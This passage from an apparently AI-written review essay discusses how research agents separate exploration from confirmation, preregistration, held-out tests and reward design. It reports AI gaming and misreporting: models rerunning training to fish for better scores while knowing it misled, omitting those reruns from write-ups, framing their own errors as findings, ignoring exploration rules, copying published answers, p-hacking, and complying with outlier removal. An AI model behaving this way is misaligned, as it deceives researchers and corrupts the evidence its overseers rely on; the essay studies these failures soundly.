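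3. When the first eligible model comes out, the researcher runs the registered analysis on it.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The answer should always be no, since the reviews predate widely available language models. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs, but an unscrupulous researcher might want that to look more common, to show that a diet worked.

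They ran each task in 11 configurations. Some used leading prompts, such as one that presented polished wording as possible evidence of AI authorship. Others changed the randomness of the output or put ten items in one prompt. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written in the review task, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs in the diet task. Across 20 models from four companies, 17 of the 23 successes in the review task (73.9%) failed on the next model released, as did 32 of the 44 in the diet task (72.7%).

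Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and Grok 4.20 came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had worked on the last model before registration failed on Grok 4.20.

In the diet task, 27% of results from configurations that had just worked on the previous model reached the threshold, compared with a base rate of 24% across all usable results. A successful manipulation was therefore barely more likely than average to work on the next model, as the protocol requires. In the review task, it was about twice as likely (26% against a base rate of 12%), and some prompts that presented ten reviews at once worked on three models in a row.

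The diet threshold was also very low, since a fair coin tossed 100 times has a 31% chance of landing heads at least 53 times. With 100 valid answers, a significant result would need 59, and only 2 of the 184 usable results in the diet task reached 59%. The experiment shows that small distortions usually don't carry over, but it provides little evidence about the larger ones a researcher would need for a significant finding.

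A dishonest researcher could try to choose a configuration that will keep working on later models. Thomas and colleagues simulated researchers who registered either the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of these manipulations still failed. When all the models came from one company, at least 50% failed, though some of those comparisons involved very few cases.

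Waiting for a newer model without registering anything wouldn't be enough, because four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that reached a threshold, and a researcher free to search could have found it. The protocol doesn't seem to hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected the difference about as often as a rerun of the same model. The delay is short, with a median of 10.3 days for someone who registers on a random day.

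However, the diaries are the same and only the instrument is new. If 60 of the 100 second days had been lower by chance, every accurate model would have produced the same misleading result. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about people's diets also need diaries they haven't analysed.

### A test period added after the search

When an agent searches for a method instead of a single hypothesis, the finished program must be fixed before the confirming data are read. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) had an agent look for better ways to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth. A simple average of the forecasts is known to be hard to beat.

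The setup has four files: written instructions, a scoring program that the agent may not change, one script that it may edit, and a log. The agent edits the script, runs the scoring program, records the result, and keeps the change only if the score improves. Discarded attempts and crashes stay in the log. Shin ran the search three times on data through 2016, for a total of 661 experiments. He assembled the data for 2017–2025 only after the searches had ended, and scored each final script on them once.

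| Search | Experiments | Error compared with the simple average, search period | Error compared with the simple average, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 14% lower | 5.5% lower |
| 2 | 228 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | 201 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

All three scripts did much worse relative to the average in the later period, and one fell below it. Without the later data, the third script would have looked better than the first. The evidence for the two that still beat the average is modest, because they were tested on only 36 quarters and neither advantage was statistically significant.

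The log also shows that the agents drifted from their task. Shin had asked for a way to tune one particular forecasting method and told them not to combine it with others. But the instructions also encouraged "more radical approaches" when they ran out of ideas, and anything that reduced the error improved the score. The second search produced a method that ranked forecasters by their recent accuracy and corrected for their latest mistake. The third stayed closest to the original method but eventually blended it with another. A fixed score defines success but leaves the agent free to change what it studies, so it is a looser commitment than a fixed claim.

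### One chance for each surprise

Fresh data also lose their value if a researcher keeps drawing more until a favourite finding passes.

Mehmet İşcan faced this temptation while studying how small language models repair programs that have failed their tests. In an earlier registered experiment, two comparisons that he hadn't planned to test stood out. Models solved more cases when they started afresh than when they saw their failed code, and more when they saw the code with the results of the failed tests than when they saw the code alone. Each difference was 18 of 290 cases, where a case was one programming task attempted by one model.

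İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, allowed each of these effects one new registered test, with no retry if it failed. The test had to use only new outputs. Both effects passed, again with a difference of exactly 18 cases (p = 0.001 and p = 0.0001).

This strict rule could easily have discarded a real effect. İşcan calculated beforehand that the two tests had a 72% and an 83% chance of succeeding if the effects were as large as they had first appeared, but only a 16% to 38% chance if they were half as large. The winner's curse made some shrinkage likely, so effects that small were a serious possibility. İşcan sensibly committed in advance to describing a failed test with an effect in the expected direction as "failed to confirm" and not as a refutation. A larger second sample would also have given a real effect a better chance of passing its only test.

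The new test used new outputs but the same 290 cases, so it guards against lucky outputs but not against something peculiar to those cases. On 60 other cases, both differences shrank to 1. A third registered comparison, which tested whether real test results helped more than generic advice, went from 15 in favour to 2 against. It is still unclear whether the effects generalise, because the successful retest reused the original cases and 60 others are too few to rule it out.

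A later, unexpected finding held up less well. Looking back at the results, İşcan noticed that on partly solved problems, showing the code and test results beat a fresh start by 10 cases. In a follow-up with new outputs for 69 such cases, the lead over a fresh start was 6 (p = 0.07), and the lead over generic advice was only 1. İşcan didn't register this follow-up. The main tests were registered internally, with timestamps in the project's own version-control system, which gives outsiders less assurance than a public registry would.

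### Counting the pilots

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies in which AI agents replace human participants, for example in negotiations or tests of judgment. Researchers must record the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the settings, and the rules for retries and refusals. They label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory. They can let later stages depend on earlier results if they write the rule beforehand, for example that they will add context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%.

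The most useful requirement is that researchers report the history of their pilot runs, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. Vaccaro showed why this matters by running 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The versions combined nine models with different prompts, questions, anchors and rules for outliers. Some showed anchoring stronger than is typical in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse.

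Suppose a researcher tries many versions of a language-model experiment, picks one with a strong effect and registers it. Running it again will probably give the same result, because the model, prompt and question do not change. With human participants, a chance pattern would often disappear in a new sample. The registered test on the model can therefore succeed without showing anything about language models in general, and readers could learn this only from the pilot history.

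Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that takes a dollar and 30 seconds to run. Vaccaro replies that preregistration is needed more when experiments are cheap, because it is easier to search for a result. Others suggest publishing the code so that anyone can rerun the study, but this only reproduces the version the researcher chose to publish. Vaccaro's replies are convincing, though she accepts that the template still depends on honest reporting. Research agents have an advantage because software can log every run. CONFIRM uses such a log to correct for the number of tests, and it rejects a claim if nobody documented how the agent arrived at it.

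Researchers can decide whether a run counts as a pilot after seeing its result. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the researchers ran a pilot of their agent system, saw the result and then froze the system unchanged. After seeing the results of three more runs, they amended their registered plan to count the pilot as the first run. They disclosed this, so readers can leave the pilot out and see whether the conclusions change.

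### When the confirming data already exist

It is safest if the confirming data don't exist yet when the agent fixes its claim. If they do exist, the agent should have no way to access them. *Scientist World* (2026), a system for testing AI scientists, creates its hidden test only after the agent's method is frozen, using a copy of the files that the agent never touched. If the test crashes, the agent has five turns to fix problems such as missing packages, but it can't change the method or look at the hidden data.

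The people running a study may need similar restraints. For *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents plan a year of experiments that they can't undo, the researchers locked 167 files, and the run would not start unless every file's hash matched. They also recorded a hash of the random seed for the test sites in advance. This kept the seed secret but let them prove later that they hadn't swapped it for a more convenient one.

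These precautions are harder to apply to data in public archives. A hash shows that a plan hasn't changed since a certain time, but not that nobody had looked at the data before then. CONFIRM's tests rely on existing collections of brain scans. Someone could run a hundred analyses on one of them outside the system, then submit the best as a new plan, with no record of the others. An agent with internet access might also download the confirming data. Shin recommends disabling internet access during the search, restricting which files the agent can open, or keeping the data out of its workspace. These restrictions don't stop the agent's owner from seeing the data, so a third party would have to hold them, as in Fafchamps and Labonne's split samples.

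None of this removes what a model learned in training. Growth figures for most of 2017–2025 were public before Shin's searches began in 2026, and he warns that test data missing from the workspace may still be in the model's memory. Even an agent that remembered only roughly that growth swung wildly in 2020 could favor methods that adapt quickly. The pandemic probably doesn't explain the best script's advantage here, because the script beat the average by even more (26%) when Shin left out 2020.

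The problem is subtler in brain imaging, where a language model may propose a hypothesis because it has read papers based on the same participants whose scans will be used to test it. Even if the plan is locked before the software opens the data, the hypothesis has already drawn on them through those papers. Registering for the next model doesn't solve this either, and may make it worse, because a newer model is more likely to have seen a public dataset in training, perhaps along with articles about its contents. Bertran and colleagues suggest using data collected after the model's training ended, which would avoid the problem provided the agent can't look them up.

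In some fields, such data take a long time to arrive. Thomas and colleagues typically had to wait less than two weeks for a new model, but another 36 quarters of economic growth data would take nine years. Researchers can instead hold back part of the existing data, though this reduces statistical power. Wei and colleagues used data kept out of the first round to retest 65 claims that had met the Full standard. Of these, 16 (25%) met it again, compared with 5 of 144 rejected claims (3%). But 22 of the other 49 passed every gate except power, so the retest data were often too few to meet the standard even when the result held up.

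Collecting enough new data for every claim would be expensive. A study needs about 350 people in two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. CONFIRM's agent tested 289 plans in one experiment, and collecting a new sample of that size for each plan would take about 100,000 people. Agents can write and lock plans far faster than anyone can recruit participants, so somebody has to decide which candidate findings to test on new data.

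## Open-ended research with no agreed measure of success

Fixing a claim before anyone reads the confirming data helps only if the agent has found a claim worth testing. In most of the studies described so far, a person had decided what the agent should work on and how to score the results. In open-ended research, the agent also has to choose the question, decide what would count as an answer, and judge when it has explored enough to commit. A confirmatory phase can test the resulting claim, but it can't show that the agent stopped exploring too soon or overlooked a better question.

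### Six days to answer an unpublished paper's question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to measure how well agents do this kind of work. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result as if they were reviewing for NeurIPS.

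They did this with two papers. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken into traits and controlled by adjusting the model's weights. The other was about a detector that raises an alarm when a certain kind of model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers for those data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional computing credits, and web access.

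The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the detector paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject"). Both reviewers criticized the choice of data and experiments, the reasoning and the writing. The agents managed the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own computing environments. Both reviewers also thought that the agents' first ideas resembled the reviewers' own early approaches.

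Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were so low that somewhat more lenient reviewers would probably still have rejected both.

The agents could also request AI reviews while they worked. Their own reviewing subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for a particular job) never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this too much weight and cited it in their final reports. With several judges and no rule about which one counts, an agent can rely on the most lenient, much as a p-hacker picks the most favourable outcome. Anyone hoping to use such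 reviews as a reward would also need to know whether the stricter AI reviewers can recognise a good paper, but Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell, because those reviewers never saw one.

### Deciding when to stop exploring

In pilot runs, the agents settled on an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues added an exploration gate. An agent couldn't start writing its paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent rated its exploration as sufficient. The gate didn't solve the problem. The personality agent planned to explore for 42 hours and evaluate three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two, and settled on its approach after five hours. The detector agent explored into the second day, but committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. Both agents acknowledged the rules about exploration time early on and later ignored them.

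Each agent first tested its most ambitious idea on a small dataset. When the idea failed this weak test, the agent tested a less ambitious one just as weakly, so it tended to end up with its least interesting idea. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

Neither agent started over, even though its own reviewer kept rejecting its approach. Both reran experiments and added checks instead. They could have started over, since both finished with more than half of their model credits unused and could have launched subagents with no record of the failed attempts.

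A rerun of the detector question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in the opposite way. The agent spent most of its time moving between hypotheses and began a larger test of one only after using most of its credits. Its $3,000 in credits ran out after just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. A longer exploration gate might have helped the first two agents, but it would not have helped this one.

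Hours are a poor measure of exploration, since the original detector agent rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours. A better rule might set a standard for the tests themselves, for example by requiring the agent, before it drops an approach, to state how large an effect it was looking for and show that its experiment would probably have detected an effect of that size.

### Null results from weak tests

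The detector agent tried several signals from inside the model, and none beat methods that ignore the model's internals. It then argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He knew from his own research that these signals don't work, so the null results were probably right. The general conclusion was the mistake, and the agent had pointed this out in its own final review.

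Weak tests make such a conclusion even less secure. Suppose an agent considers six approaches, each with an independent 30% chance of working, so there is an 88% chance that at least one works. It tests each one with an experiment that has only 30% power and a 5% false-positive rate. After a null result, the chance that the approach works is still

0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.24.

After six null results, the chance that at least one approach works has fallen only from 88% to 81%. With 90% power, it would have fallen to 23%.

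Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden experiments or misrepresented data to tell a better story, although 7 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected p-hacking or selective reporting. The agents dropped marketable claims when the evidence went against them. But some collaborators thought settling early on a negative result was similar to gaming the task. The agents had to hand in a paper, and a null result is the easiest finding to produce.

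Separate phases still make sense for the narrower claims that come out of such work. The personality agent, for instance, found that training a model to imitate only the style of harmful answers didn't make it misbehave more widely. Somebody could lock that claim and test it with more training data. But an agent exploring without a given measure of success also needs to be able to stop with only a log of what it tried, without making a claim.

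### Newer models

AI companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-ups with some of them, and the research group Epoch AI has tested several on its own staff's work. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In the research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings, which seems very similar to the early commitment in the August study.

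A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye had found in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. These tasks suggest that the weakness in judgment has persisted through several model releases, though they are narrower than a six-day project and so don't show how newer models would score on the two unpublished papers.

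A fixed measure of success brings different problems. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that paper's gains, after an adjustment for slower training. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would raise their scores. The transcripts show that they knew this was misleading, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

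GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. When it had a score to raise, it looked for gains from random noise, but on the open-ended detector question it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. One run on one paper can't establish the cause of this difference. Still, an agent can inflate a score, and when there is no score, it has to decide for itself whether its work is good enough.

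### Keeping a record of what each claim rests on

Some researchers have tried to organise exploration better instead of only making it longer. *Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a system that receives a dataset with descriptions of its variables but no question, and has to return claims. The system keeps a written record of the patterns it has noticed, the hypotheses that might explain them, the evidence so far and the status of each claim.

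The agent makes decisions at two levels. At the upper level, it chooses whether to open an investigation, deepen it, switch to another, retire it or stop altogether. At the lower level, it compares an investigation's main hypothesis with alternatives, including the possibility that the pattern is an artifact, and marks each one as supported, weakened, refuted or inconclusive. In one dataset, it noticed that faster reading went with a larger loss of accuracy in dyslexic readers than in others. A statistical model supported the pattern, and differences between pages didn't explain it, but a robustness check was inconclusive, so the agent recorded the claim as partially supported and worded it cautiously.

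Chen and colleagues tested the system on 40 datasets, with a limit of 40 code runs on each. A language model judge scored every claim from 1 to 5 on how well the evidence supported it and on how much it added to a simple first analysis. A claim counted as high-quality if it scored at least 4 on both. The system produced 23% more high-quality claims than its closest competitor, and the judge preferred the system's full set of claims on 31 of the 40 datasets. Elsewhere the paper gives the advantage as 6.25 percentage points, which would match the 23% figure if about 27% of the competitor's claims were high-quality.

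These results show that the claims match the analyses offered in support of them, but not that the claims would hold up in new data. The judge saw each claim and its evidence but not the intermediate work, so it couldn't take into account how many other patterns the agent had looked at. The "supported" label is therefore useful for deciding which candidate findings to confirm first, but those findings still need to be confirmed.

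The record addresses two of the failures in the August study. An agent that has to mark a weak test as inconclusive is less likely to treat it as a refutation, and a list of open investigations lets the agent return to them later. Nobody has yet shown that the record works over several days, or when the agent has to collect its own data.

### Two phases on the same data

ExperiGen, from February 2026, also has two phases, but they aren't an exploratory phase and a confirmatory one. Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, designed it to search texts, images and online discussions for hypotheses about a chosen outcome, such as whether an argument changes someone's mind. The search has an outer and an inner loop:

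1. In the outer loop, one agent proposes a hypothesis that is plausible and unlike those already accepted.
2. In the inner loop, a second agent works out how to measure it, chooses what to adjust for and runs a statistical test.
3. The first agent uses the result to refine the hypothesis, and the second tests it again, up to *T* times.
4. The system accepts a version only if its p-value is below α/*T*, then returns to the outer loop.

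In an illustrative example, longer counterarguments seem more persuasive. Longer ones also cite more sources, so the agents would test length again while adjusting for citations. Without such checks, a search can easily find a misleading pattern. In the US Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was associated with whichever party held the majority. An earlier method had concluded that the phrase marks a speaker as a Republican, but that pattern reversed in other sessions.

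Sengupta and colleagues report finding two to four times as many statistically significant hypotheses as earlier methods. The hypotheses also predicted outcomes 7 to 17 percentage points better on average. Professors reviewed 25 of them and rated 88% of those as moderately or strongly novel.

However, the correction covers only the refinements of a single starting hypothesis. Suppose the outer loop proposes 50 hypotheses, all false, and each goes through five independent tests at a threshold of 0.05/5, or 0.01. The chance of at least one false discovery across all 250 tests is then 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. Refinement also reuses the data adaptively, which REUSE is meant to control.

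The discoveries still have some support. Data scientists who checked them by hand judged fewer than 5% to be false, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods. The best evidence comes from a live experiment with a large consumer brand, in which the system's ideas about what influences sign-ups produced a 344% increase (p < 10⁻⁶). That experiment tested the ideas on new data, but it came after the two phases, and it isn't evidence for hypotheses about persuasion or politics that nobody tested in the same way.

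### What a reward for exploration could pay for

A reward that doesn't depend on results would remove the motive to fish for a better score. But if it were the same for any honest result, it would also have fully rewarded the detector agent for its overconfident null result. Registered reports avoid this by having reviewers assess the plan in advance, which they can't do when an exploration has no plan. The reward has to depend on something else, and there are at least four candidates.

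| Reward for | Behaviour it buys | How it goes wrong | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of search | Trying several approaches before committing | Many shallow tests, or one idea in different words | ExperiGen's prompts ask for novelty |
| A complete log | Keeping failed runs on record | Padding, and careful records of poor research | Several systems keep logs; paying for them is a proposal |
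| Surprise | Testing ideas whose results could change the agent's mind | Flukes, faulty experiments and overreaction to weak evidence | Guides the search in AutoDiscovery; a cue in StatefulDiscovery |
| Later confirmation | Careful choice of candidate findings | Safe predictions, and long delays before payment | A proposal; ExperiGen's live experiment was a check, not a reward |

Rewarding breadth would have discouraged the personality agent from ignoring two of its three methods. It would have done little to help the detector agent, which tried six approaches but tested them badly. ExperiGen measures novelty partly by a language model's judgment of how different two hypotheses are, and an agent rewarded on that measure could learn to describe one idea in several ways. The reward could instead require an adequate test of each approach, but someone would then have to define "adequate". Breadth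 is also hard to measure when the agent is still working out which concepts apply, because nobody can yet list what it should cover.

A complete log is valuable whatever the agent finds, but such logs are scarce. Of the 24 working systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* examined, 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. An agent's own account can't replace the log. In the study by Owen and Bye, Fable 5 mentioned its repeated runs only in passing in its write-up and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out, but the transcripts showed them all. Rewarding agents for longer logs would encourage pointless runs, so it makes more sense to require a complete log before rewarding anything else. Even a complete log doesn't improve the research itself. The agents in the August study kept detailed records, but nobody wanted the two papers they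 produced.

Surprise comes closest to what people usually mean by a discovery. AutoDiscovery, a system from the research institute Ai2 and one of the competitors that Chen and colleagues tested, uses a measure called Bayesian surprise to decide which hypotheses to pursue. It samples a language model's answers to estimate the model's beliefs. In general, if someone gives a hypothesis probability *p* before seeing the data and *q* afterwards, the surprise in bits is

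q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Raising a claim's probability from 20% to 90% scores 1.65 bits, and so does lowering it from 80% to 10%. Refuting an expected claim therefore scores as much as confirming an unlikely one, which removes the usual preference for positive results. Moving from 85% to 90% scores only about 0.02 bits, so there is little point in testing what everyone already believes.

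But this reward still depends on the result, because it favors results that depart from expectations, including flukes. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses that each have a 1% chance of being true, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. It will get about 8 true positives and 50 false ones. After a significant result, a careful reader would therefore raise the probability that the hypothesis is true from 1% to only 14%, for a surprise of 0.35 bits. A credulous model that jumped to 90% would score 5.5 bits, more than fifteen times as much. Training the model that reports its beliefs on the same reward would teach it to overreact.

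Faulty experiments can also produce surprising results. Africa thought the personality agent's finding about style was significant because it went against expectations. But he also suspected that the agent's failure to produce the wider misbehaviour was largely due to its small, hand-written training sets. If so, the result would be surprising more because of how the experiment was done than because of how language models behave.

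StatefulDiscovery uses surprise more cautiously. The agent writes down the effect it expects before each analysis, and it can investigate a result that departs from that expectation as a new pattern. Chen and colleagues call this signal heuristic and don't treat it as a statistical test. If a surprise leads only to a closer look, a fluke wastes some computing time, whereas an agent rewarded for surprises has a reason not to look more closely. The system's advantage over AutoDiscovery doesn't show which use of surprise is better, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

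The remaining option is to reward the agent for candidate findings that later survive a confirmatory test. The reward again depends on results, but these come later, from data the agent hasn't searched. This gives the agent a reason to look for artifacts and discard flukes before submitting. If failures aren't penalized, though, the agent does best by submitting everything it has, since 5% of false candidates will pass by luck.

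Suppose each success earns 1 point and each submission costs 0.2. If a candidate has probability *q* of being true, and the test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the expected payment is

0.8q + 0.05(1 − q) − 0.2 = 0.75q − 0.15.

This is positive only when *q* is above 20%, so the charge keeps out wild guesses. It also keeps out long shots that might be worth far more than an ordinary finding. A claim that is certain to be true earns the most, so an agent could do very well by confirming the obvious.

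One remedy would be to reward claims that are both confirmed and surprising. Independent forecasters could estimate each claim's chance of passing before the test, and a success would bring a larger reward if they had thought it unlikely. The agent would then gain nothing by overreacting to its own evidence, because it would control neither the forecast nor the test. However, lucky false positives would bring the largest reward per success, so unlikely claims would need a stricter test with more data. The reward might also take years to arrive in fields where new data come slowly. Some of the best exploratory work would still go unrewarded, such as a new concept or a better way to measure something, because it may not produce a testable claim until much later, and then perhaps for someone else.

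## Gaming at the line between exploration and confirmation

Once credit depends on a claim passing a confirmatory test, researchers and agents have a reason to get weak claims through it. They can do this without inventing data, because a two-phase scheme relies on facts that outsiders usually can't see, such as what somebody already knew when they registered a claim, how many other claims they considered, and how many times they tried. There are seven main ways to exploit this. People do some of them deliberately, but an automated system can do the same things because of how its designers let it choose results.

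### Registering a test whose outcome is already known

A researcher with a public dataset can run an analysis, see that it gives the desired result, and then register it. The date stamp is genuine, but the registered test adds no evidence because it is certain to pass.

An agent may know the outcome of an analysis without running it. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had agents test hypotheses on several datasets, including a well-known one about soccer referees. In pilot runs, some agents recalled the published findings instead of analysing the data.

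In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested how seeing the expected answer affects coding agents. They gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the data and code from published studies and asked them to reproduce particular results. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the right answer was to say so. Both agents did this every time when they didn't have the published article. When they had it, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because they tended to copy the number from the article.

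New data, or data that a third party holds back, would solve the problem but require a long wait or a smaller sample. Withholding the published article from the agent is easier, but it also removes useful context. Codex produced no answer on 17.8% of all tasks without the article and 12.2% with it. Hiding the article also doesn't erase what the model learned in training. For one dataset, Bertran and colleagues reversed the direction of the original hypothesis. This makes a remembered finding less useful, but an agent that remembers the result can reverse it too.

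### Running many explorations and disclosing one

Researchers who run many exploratory analyses mislead readers when they report one as if it were the only one, with a p-value calculated from the same data.

Projects where many teams analyse one dataset show how much choice a researcher has. In a 2018 project, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. The organisers reported all 29 results, but one person with a coding agent can now produce that many analyses and report whichever one they like.

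Bertran and colleagues had AI agents built on four language models run 4,946 analyses of three datasets. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and left the other choices to the agents. Agents reached opposite conclusions from the same data. The instructions given to the agents ranged from a sceptical description of the hypothesis to open encouragement to p-hack. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the p-hacking instructions than with the sceptical ones.

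A separate AI auditor read every transcript and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented output. It rejected 57% of the runs whose instructions encouraged p-hacking, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions. But the instructions still shifted the conclusions among the runs that passed. An auditor who checks analyses one at a time can't tell that someone chose one from many, because the chosen analysis may be sound. If 30% of sound analyses support a claim, a user who runs ten has a 97% chance of getting at least one that supports it.

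Bertran and colleagues want authors to publish the whole range of results along with their prompts, as they would publish code and data. This would help readers a lot, but the range depends on which models and prompts the author tried, and a dishonest author can leave some out. The share of agents that support a claim also isn't the probability that the claim is true, since the agents may all make the same mistake.

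Newer agents select results heavily even when nobody suggests p-hacking. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from a single planned test. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol was at 88%. Some agents corrected for multiple tests, but this didn't bring the false-positive rate back to 5%, because they had decided which tests to count after seeing the data.

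### Rerunning the agent to measure its selection

Because an agent can start again with no memory of the data, Gunsilius and colleagues can correct its p-value after it has finished:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis, with its code and a p-value, *p*.
2. The researcher draws random subsamples of the data and runs that code on each. This sorts them into favourable subsamples, where the p-value is *p* or lower, and the rest.
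3. Fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, analyse subsamples from both groups. The researcher records how often they choose the same analysis.

If the agent chooses it on a share a₁ of the favourable subsamples and a₀ of the others, the corrected p-value is

p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

Suppose the agent reports p = 0.03, and that it chooses the same analysis on 60% of favourable subsamples but only 30% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.291), or about 0.058, which is no longer significant. If the agent had chosen the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03.

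In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate down to near 5%. On data from a famous study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Rerunning an agent is therefore a better check for selective reporting than relying on its assurance that it hasn't been selective.

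Most of the method's running time goes to rerunning the agent. In some experiments, choosing an analysis took the agent up to 157,000 times as long as running the chosen code. The method also assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and selects in much the same way on smaller samples. It doesn't cover time series, and it treats the prompt as fixed, so it misses any selection by a person who rewrote the prompt after seeing results. It is least useful for open-ended work, because an agent told to find something interesting may choose a different analysis on every run, which leaves too few repeats to estimate either share.

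### Sending an idea back until it passes

After 14 independent tests at the 5% level, a false claim is more likely than not to have passed at least once.

A milder version is to add participants a few at a time and stop when the result becomes significant. Kawahara and Iwase (2026), in the Japanese article *生成AIは研究不正をどこまで拒否するのか* ("How far does generative AI refuse research misconduct?"), report that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all went along with this sort of arbitrary stopping at least 75% of the time. When asked to remove outliers after the fact, Claude consistently refused, but ChatGPT complied 30% of the time and Gemini more than 80%. The refusals varied from one attempt to the next, so a user could ask again. With a 30% chance each time, at least one of three independent requests would succeed about 66% of the time.

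İşcan's one-chance rule stops repeated attempts but can reject real effects. Registering for the next language model has a similar benefit, because only the first eligible model counts. A more forgiving rule would let researchers try again at a stricter threshold. They could use 2.5% for the first attempt and 1.25% for the second, halving it each time after that, so the total false-positive risk never exceeds 5%. A study with 80% power at the 5% level has 71% power at 2.5% and 62% at 1.25%, so each retry would need a larger sample to have the same chance of success.

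Both rules require somebody to recognise a retry. An agent whose claim about teenagers fails can submit one about people under 25 and call it new. Gunsilius and colleagues use an agent to decide whether two analyses have the same model and null hypothesis. A registry could screen submissions this way, but it would miss the switch to under-25s because a different population counts as a different analysis. A looser comparison would catch the switch but would also block some legitimate follow-up studies.

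### Letting held-back results guide the search

People can leak held-back results without handing over any data. A supervisor who has seen the held-back half of a dataset might suggest that a student look more closely at older patients. Following that suggestion, the student finds an effect in older patients and confirms it in the held-back half.

The designs of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 let test scores leak into the selection of studies. Luo and colleagues measured the effect on an invented classification task, which the language models couldn't have seen in training. From each of 20 projects, they took five candidate studies that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the study with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system's own selection mechanism chose among the five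 candidates ten times per project. If the mechanism had not used the test scores, reversing them would not have affected its choices.

| Rank on training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
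| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

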